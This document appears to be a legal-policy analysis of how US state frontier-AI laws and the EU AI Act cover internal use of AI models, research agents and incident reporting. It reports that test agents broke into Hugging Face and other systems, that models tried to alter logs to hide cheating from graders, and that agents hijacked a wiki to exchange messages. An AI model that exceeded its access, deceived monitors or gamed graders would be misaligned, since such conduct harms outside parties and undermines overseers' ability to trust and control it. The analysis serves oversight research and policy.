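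A contractor that hosts the model and runs the agents on the developer's instructions is harder to classify, because the model is available to it for use but all the work is for the developer. Illinois auditors will have to examine how the developer's internal controls work among its employees and contractors, as if both were part of the same operation, but California removed contractors from its bill's whistleblower protections and kept employees. A sensible test would treat the model as deployed if the contractor may use it for its own business.

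Some outside work may fall under neither the deployment rules nor the internal-use rules. If a contractor receives a model mainly to help develop or test it, the exception applies and the model is not deployed. But calling this internal use is odd, because the contractor's staff are running the model on the contractor's premises. A developer could therefore argue that it owes neither a transparency report nor an internal-use summary. Its framework would still apply, because that covers all its frontier models.

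#### A partner that uses one model to build another

Suppose a developer gives model A to a partner, whose agents use it to build model B. The exception covers developing or evaluating "the" frontier model, which most naturally means the model the partner received. The partner is developing B, not A, so the developer has deployed A and must publish a transparency report. Illinois added "researching" to the exception, but the result is the same, because the word covers research on model A, such as a study of how it computes its answers, and not research done with A's help.

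The developer could argue that B is a version of A. This is plausible if the partner makes B by fine-tuning A, since the definition of a frontier model counts fine-tuning and other later modifications towards a model's total computation. The argument is much less plausible if the partner trains B from scratch. The developer could also say that it gave the partner access mainly to find weaknesses in A, and that B was a by-product. The exception depends on the "primary purpose", but the laws do not specify whether the developer's purpose or the partner's counts.

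If the developer builds B itself, the exception doesn't matter because there is no third party. The public gets a report on A only if the agents work for a partner, even if they would do the same work with the same model inside the developer. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, since agents inside the developer may well have more access to its code and training systems.

#### A third party whose only user is an agent

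As in product law, a customer is still a third party even if only its agents call the model, so the developer has deployed the model. A developer's own agent does not become a third party by calling a model. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another organization or group, which does not include software.

The transparency report is addressed to the public, so it remains useful when all the users are programs. The only item in it that requires a human is the contact mechanism, which must let a "natural person" communicate with the developer.

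#### "Extensively"

Kwon and Casper point out that none of the texts they studied defines when internal use becomes extensive. The test could be how long or how much the developer has used the model, how closely the model is connected to other systems, or how far the developer relies on its output. These tests give different results for research agents. A pipeline might make millions of calls a day for a team of five, which is extensive by volume but not by number of people.

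Only the duty to review assessments and safeguards before a decision is limited to extensive internal use. The framework must also describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, whether or not it is extensive, and the summaries cover "any" assessment of those risks. A developer that called its pipeline a small experiment could therefore skip the review before expanding the pipeline, but its other duties would still apply.

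New York could settle the question by regulation, since its office may adopt rules to implement the law. California has no comparable power. Every year from 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but lawmakers did not ask it to review "deploy" or "extensively".

### When the duties start

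In December 2026 only California's law is in force. It took effect at the start of the year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties in Illinois start a year later.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on deployment | In force | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Public framework, including internal use | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
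| Confidential internal-use summary | In force | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | In force, within 15 days | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours |
| Statement identifying the developer | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | 1 January 2028 |

It is unclear when Illinois will first require transparency reports and internal-use summaries, because the act gives a 2028 date for the framework and the audits but no date for these documents. The omission suggests that they start with the rest of the act in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists transparency reports in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date, while Levi and colleagues expressly attach that date only to the framework and the audit. If the summaries do start in 2027, they may contain little in the first year,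 because Illinois will not yet require a framework that commits the developer to assessing its internal use.

The statement identifying the developer is required in more situations than the other documents. From January, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed one, so a company that only trains a model or uses it internally must file too. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but does not have to list any models.

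New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It might not cover a research model in a Texas data center if all the staff who work with it are in California. But if employees in New York direct the agents, the model is arguably operating partly in New York.

### Three gaps, and what Illinois changed

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They looked at whether each text covers internal deployment, whether its checks can keep up with a constantly changing system, and whether a regulator could find out what a company is running. Because they studied texts and not companies, they can show how a developer might avoid oversight but not how often this happens.

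They identified three gaps. First, the scope of the rules is unclear, and the main example in the state laws is the word "extensively". Second, assessments happen at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Third, regulators lack information because nearly everything they know about an internal model comes from its developer.

To illustrate the second problem, Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools and tasks throughout February. By March the system may have very different abilities. But the company decides what counts as a substantial modification, and it can treat each change as minor. It might report the result in its next quarterly summary, but by then the system will have changed again. A company can also split one assessed model into several variants that develop separately. The state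 laws still compare well with the other texts here, none of which requires reports as often as every three months.

The more basic problem is that a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about if a model has not been released. The state offices receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in California or New York for independently checking those summaries.

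Illinois has since narrowed this last gap. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

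The act limits this audit to one section, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. That section contains the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. An auditor could therefore compare a summary with the assessment behind it and check whether the company followed its own framework when it gave its research agents more work. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports, which are outside that section. The auditor judges compliance rather than safety, so a developer that has followed a weak framework can pass.

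In one of the audit rules, lawmakers slip back into thinking about released models. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". For a model that the company never deploys, this period has no obvious beginning or end. Levi and colleagues paraphrase it as the life of the model plus five years, which would solve the problem but differs from the law's wording.

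Illinois did little about the other two gaps. It copied the word "extensively" without defining it, and its research exception makes the scope slightly less clear. An annual audit may reveal that a developer ignored its own criteria for reassessing a changed model, but the developer still chooses those criteria.

### The summaries in practice

There is little public evidence of how California's internal-use summaries have worked in their first year. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that links to a secure portal where developers can submit the summaries and anyone can report an incident. The page does not list the number of summaries received, and their contents are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell from the page whether developers have described their research agents or whether the office has asked any developer for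 more detail.

California's first annual report will not fill this gap, because the law does not require it to cover internal-use summaries. The state's list of agency reports gives the report's subject as critical safety incidents and its due date as 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The report will describe incidents anonymously, so the public will not know which models posed the threat, as Johnson (2025) noted. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

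How the offices handle the summaries may matter more than the wording of the laws. Ziosi (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences for AI governance across the United States and abroad. An office could learn a lot about automated research by reading the summaries closely and asking questions. If it only filed them, it would not learn of a problem until the developer reported an incident.

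### Incidents during internal use

The duty to report a critical safety incident does not depend on deployment. It applies to every frontier developer, large or not, and the states' reporting forms must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use. The three laws recognize the same four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
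- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception category is the most relevant to research agents because it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. An agent that hid its changes to the training code from the company's monitors might qualify. Deception in an ordinary coding test counts if it is serious enough, but tests designed to provoke deception are excluded. The model must also deceive its own developer. If an agent broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer, the developer would have to report it only if the agent caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or injured someone after the developer lost control of it.

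The duty is also limited to frontier models. A pipeline may use many smaller models to sort data or grade results, and the laws in California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving these smaller models.

California's provisions, as published on Counsel Stack, give the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

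Automation makes it less certain when these deadlines start. If a monitoring agent records suspicious behavior on Monday and no employee reads the record until Friday, the company could say that it discovered the incident on Friday. A regulator could reply that the company had the facts in its logs on Monday. The regulator's argument seems stronger in New York and Illinois, where the deadline can start when the developer learns the facts, even if it has not yet concluded that an incident occurred. But the laws do not settle whether a company has learned something that only its software has recorded.

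These limits became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

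## OpenAI's unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the legal triggers because it involved both a commercial OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers. OpenAI ran both on the same tests, and agents using each model got into Hugging Face's systems, but the EU AI Act may cover only one of the models.

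### What the models were doing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to find a flaw in some software and exploit it. OpenAI said in a technical report published that August that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. It had meant to keep the models off the internet.

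Each agent got its task from the evaluation. The agents also left messages for one another on a shared server, asking for files and passing on login credentials, so they got some of their information from other agents. OpenAI's staff chose the test, but nobody told the agents to attack another company. The agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tasks.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also used an account at another company to store stolen material and broke into an application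 run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on 20 July, told Hugging Face and announced it the next day.

### In training, in testing or in use

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the model was an internal-only research prototype, "never intended for public release", and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

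The technical report gives more detail on the model's status:

- **Testing.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running evaluations.
- **Use.** A small number of OpenAI's staff used the model for internal research.
- **Training.** OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model on 25 July, so training had apparently continued until then. It also stopped work on models derived from it.

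OpenAI was evaluating the model during the break-in. The model was also in use inside the company and probably still in training, and each status raises a different question under the AI Act.

The evaluation was a test, so it may fall under Article 2(8), the exemption for research before first use. The staff's use of the model is harder to exempt. If they were only running experiments on it, that was still development. If they were using it to do other research, OpenAI may have put a system into service for its own use, and Article 2(8) would no longer apply. OpenAI would then need Article 2(6), the exemption for scientific research. That exemption looks doubtful because OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and both abilities are valuable in products.

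OpenAI has described the staff's work only as "internal research" and doesn't say in its report whether any of the staff were in Europe, so outsiders can't tell whether the company put a system into service in the EU.

The change from "pre-release" to "never intended for public release" also has legal consequences. The European Commission applies some duties during development to models intended for the market. Those duties would seem to cover a pre-release model but not a prototype that the company never meant to sell. The later description may be accurate, but only the developer knows what it intends, and it can change its mind. A company that never plans a release could also argue that its model stays in the exempt period before release for its whole life, unless someone shows that the company put the model to use.

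### GPT-5.6 Sol's part and its market status

Sol was probably on sale when the break-in happened. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI called only the other model "pre-release", and in the technical report it contrasted the agents in the test with "the GPT-5.6 that is commercially available to external users". But neither document gives Sol's release date, so customers may not yet have had it between 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet, and 13 July.

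The research model's agents carried out the main chain of attacks, and Sol's agents did much less. One of Sol's agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials. Another read ten protected rows of a dataset, and a third copied a few private rows into a public dataset.

OpenAI stresses that it ran Sol without the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the tools and instructions from Codex, its commercial coding agent, could cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the rate in the test setup. This matters for judging the product's safety but does not change Sol's legal status, because the EU's main safety duties apply to the model, not to the tools and instructions around it.

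| | Research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plans | Never intended for release | Commercial model |
| Users in July | Evaluation agents, a few staff | Evaluation agents, probably customers |
| Part in the break-in | Main chain of attacks | A few smaller intrusions |
| Placed on the EU market | Uncertain | Probably |
| EU exemption for testing before release | Arguable | Not available once on sale |
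| California transparency report | Not required | Required on release |
| California incident report | Probably not required | Probably not required |

### Why this incident was reportable in the EU and the next may not be

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

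*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. It also noted that OpenAI informed the AI Office.

Whether the incident must be reported under the Act could depend on luck, because the two models differ in status. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act applies most clearly to Sol, but copying a few rows of data, as Sol's agents did, might not be serious enough. The research model's agents did far more damage, but the Act may not cover that model. Article 55 covers "relevant information about serious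 incidents", so if Sol's involvement makes the event reportable, it would be hard to leave the research model out of the report.

If OpenAI had run the test on the research model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same damage. But OpenAI could then have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office, because it had never placed that model on the market.

That argument could still fail if the research model came from the same large pre-training run as a model on sale, because the Commission's guidelines would then treat the two as one model. OpenAI says the research model was "comparable in scale" to Sol, which suggests it was large enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. But models of similar size can come from different pre-training runs. The technical report does not identify the research model's run, which could determine whether the Act covers the model.

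On 19 July, agents using a third model, also internal-only, broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The break-in played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that this model was not intended for release either. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but was "a distinct model with different post-training". If it shared Astra's pre-training run, different post-training would not make it a separate model under the guidelines. The Act's duties during development would then have applied to a model that OpenAI regarded as purely internal.

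### The argument from the research exemption

Some lawyers think the Act does not cover any of this. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development, and said lawmakers had never envisaged such escapes.

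Scannell's textual argument is good, because placing on the market and putting into service both require someone to supply something, which doesn't happen when a model escapes. But the argument works better for the research model than for Sol. If Sol was already on sale when OpenAI tested it, its exemption under Article 2(8) had ended.

The same article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The agents did reach real companies, which could help the Commission, but the definition fits the incident poorly because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the test environment.

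The Commission has defended its authority in two ways. In September it said that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement, as quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In October an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

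The official's version is easy to defend as policy because it would not cover ordinary research but would apply when outsiders are harmed. It is harder to support from the text of the Act, because affecting the market is different from placing something on the market, and EU product law generally requires a voluntary step by the producer. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

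The two accounts also imply different duties. If the Act applies from pre-training, OpenAI had to assess the risk of an escape before it ran the test. If the Act becomes enforceable only after an escape, it is unclear how the Commission could fault a company for not taking precautions earlier. The September account is better supported because it matches the Commission's guidelines, but it applies only to models the Act covers.

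Even then, some of the AI Office's powers would be of little use. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider can't recall a model that isn't on the market. OpenAI had also already deactivated and encrypted this one. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut a model down and is using a different one. Pandit thought the more important question was how to prevent the next incident.

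### Why the state laws missed both models

In July only California's law was in force. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model, but this duty probably applied to neither model, because it requires a particular kind of harm.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that only one reporting category, deceiving the developer, could apply to the incident, since the other three require injury or catastrophic harm. They considered the deception possible but unproven. They thought the exception for tests designed to provoke deception did not cover OpenAI's test, because it measured hacking ability. Their main doubt was whether the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was very far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

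OpenAI's report in August, a month after Arnold and Llerena wrote, strengthened the case for reporting. OpenAI called the break-in the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and described the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape. A regulator could cite that description as evidence of increased risk, although a greater risk of cyberattacks does not necessarily mean a greater risk of catastrophe.

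OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the evaluator. The models were targeting the automated graders, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they had tried to get around human reviewers. The attempts did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors received.

Lawmakers probably did not consider whether deceiving a grader counts as deceiving the developer. The grader is OpenAI's software and runs checks for OpenAI, so a model that tricks it is arguably deceiving the company. Otherwise, a developer that left all its checking to software might never have a reportable case of deception. But the law requires the model to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and a program that scores a test may be neither.

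The public would have learned little about the research model from the other California documents. OpenAI never made the model available to a third party, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on it. Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI "deployed" systems more capable than anything the public had, but they use the word in its broader sense. Any assessment of catastrophic risks from using the model internally would have gone into a confidential summary. The transparency report for Sol would have been public, but it would have described the commercial model with its usual safeguards, and the test ran without them.

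Laws that do not mention AI can apply whether or not a model counts as deployed. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### Reports on OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI's record of reporting to the EU is uneven. In May 2026, its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required on this incident. That suggests the Commission considered at least some incidents in testing reportable before the dispute in October.

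In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring, wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission later said the company had filed an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires a report without undue delay. A company may report an incident as a precaution, so the filing does not show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's view of the law.

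The type of incident can matter as much as the status of the model. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the first category, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which the model did not behave as its developer intended. The company said that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026), and promised a voluntary framework.

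Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Johnston wanted lawmakers to expand the laws because voluntary disclosure has limits.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Faisal (2026) reported in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet.

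Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, apparently differed in legal status. If the first two were on the market at the time, OpenAI's case was not the only one to involve both commercial and internal models, and the exemption for testing before release could cover at most one of Anthropic's three incidents.

Because the state laws do not count access mainly for evaluation as deployment, the unreleased model could run in an outside partner's tests, and reach a third company's systems, without Anthropic ever having deployed it. In the EU, Anthropic could say that it had sent the model out for testing, while the Commission could ask whether handing it to another business already counted as supply. Testing a model outside the developer makes it harder to control, but does not clearly mean the model has been released.

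### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers about three weeks after the break-in. Providers' duties had already applied for a year. By 21 September, when Soares's article appeared, the Commission had sent AI providers its first formal requests for information.

On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Euronews, the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported.

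In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She did not name any companies. The same day, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin wrote in a summary of the report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient.

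Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin that month, although the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

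The requests were for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. Effects on those organizations would matter most if the Commission relied on the argument about effects on the EU market. But people familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That case would depend on duties that existed before the agents escaped. For Sol, the Commission could argue that such duties existed because the provider of a commercial model must manage its risks throughout the model's life. For the research model, it would first have to show a shared training run with a model on the market, or a system in service in the Union. The AI Office can demand the training records and staff locations that would settle those facts, but OpenAI could still dispute in court whether the facts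 bring the model under the Act.

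## Anthropic's use of its own models to build their successors

The public learned about OpenAI's research model because agents using it broke into another company. Anthropic has disclosed much more about the models it uses internally, including the day it began using one of them, Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can use that date to check which legal triggers the model met and when.

### Mythos Preview from first use to limited release

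Anthropic began using the first early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Training results had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Such a review checks for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's infrastructure.

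California did not require a transparency report that day, because no third party had access. The state's rules on internal use did apply. "Widespread" use presumably counts as "extensive" use, so Anthropic had to cover the decision in its public framework and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks. On a three-month schedule, the state might not have received that summary until late May.

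Whether the EU AI Act covered the model depends on who had access to it. If employees in Europe could use the model with its tools, Anthropic had arguably put a system into service in the Union, which under Recital 97 would mean it had also placed the model on the market. If only staff in the United States and their agents used it, the Act may not have covered the model yet, unless it came from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale.

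Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, for safety testing. California's exception for evaluation covers that kind of access, so the testing did not count as deployment.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that organizations maintaining important software infrastructure could use Mythos Preview, but only for cybersecurity. It kept the model off general sale largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic had deployed the model under California law, because the partners are third parties that use it to protect software, not to help Anthropic evaluate it. The system card Anthropic published that day could serve as the transparency report. Giving even one partner in the EU access would probably have placed the model on the market there. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its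 general-purpose models in Europe, but that doesn't show that any European partner had access.

Companies use the words "deploy" and "release" loosely. In its system card, for example, Anthropic wrote of "deploying" the model for internal use in February. It also wrote that it had decided to "release" the model to a few partners, but stated in a footnote that "the model has not been released".

A wider release of Mythos Preview would not have faced a further legal test, because the first supply of a model, however small, triggers both the Californian and the European rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, it still described Mythos Preview as its most capable model. Mythos Preview's successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were new models, so they needed their own transparency reports once third parties could use them. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers that detect hacking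 requests and route them to Opus 4.8.

The public learned about the internal use six weeks after it began. The model changed in the meantime, so the 24-hour review covered an early version, while most of the tests in the system card used the final one. Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluations it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of trusting too much in its monitoring of their reasoning.

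### What Anthropic's policy requires before and after internal use

Anthropic says it arranged the 24-hour review because it was worried about this model. Its standing rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The company addresses legal duties such as California's in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy does not necessarily break the law.

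Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds of ability or use that call for stronger safeguards. Two of them can apply to a model that never leaves the company:

- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.
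- **Automated research and development.** Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically. For the second option, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause.

For the first threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in public Risk Reports. For the second, it plans ambitious security projects, systematic alignment assessments and an "eyes on everything" system. This system would collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. Anthropic's summary of these plans includes no test that a model must pass before staff or agents may use it.

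The plans therefore depend heavily on monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic expected to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its models at the time, with some redactions. Anthropic explained in April that it had to publish an update between reports if it *released* a model significantly more capable than those in the last one. Under that rule, research agents could use an unreleased model for months before its first public assessment. Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May.

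Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic published less about overall risk but committed to stricter consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In March 2025 it set two thresholds for AI research, one for automating entry-level work and the other for dramatically faster progress. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder.

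Version 3.0 replaced this scheme two weeks later, on the day Mythos Preview went into internal use. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says it remains free to pause. For oversight of research agents, this means outsiders get a fuller account of the risk but have less reason to expect that a bad assessment would stop the work.

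### The fourfold gain in productivity

Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also disclosed that staff in an internal survey reported an average fourfold productivity gain from the model. This figure averages their impressions and does not measure the work they finished. In the system card, Anthropic called reports from internal users "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

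Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the 4x figure was unclear. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic was as well off as if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour. The author would expect powerful AI far sooner if that were true, but doubted that Anthropic meant this.

Anthropic had used a staff survey before, in its February Risk Report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

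Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity might not have met Anthropic's threshold, which is based on how fast AI improves. Anthropic clarified this on 2 April, five days before it published the system card. In the policy's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an improvement of about 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

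In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculated how much extra labor this would take. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. In her simple model, researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so with the same computing power, progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling algorithmic progress therefore takes nine times the labor. Four times the labor would double algorithmic progress but make AI as a whole improve only one and a half times as fast.

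Cotra herself estimated that a gain of about tenfold was needed by November, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. That agreement is suggestive, but the staff reports have the same weakness as the surveys.

In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but after interviewing its human researchers, the company credited them with the faster progress. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model, and said it could not publish the supporting details.

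### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). California's law did not require Anthropic to tell the public that the model existed. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

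Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company figures showing that in August Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

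People still start much of this work, but that may change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic was at the third of several steps in AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and "most agents are kicked off by Claude". The main user of a Claude model would then be another Claude model, and people would mainly look at exceptions.

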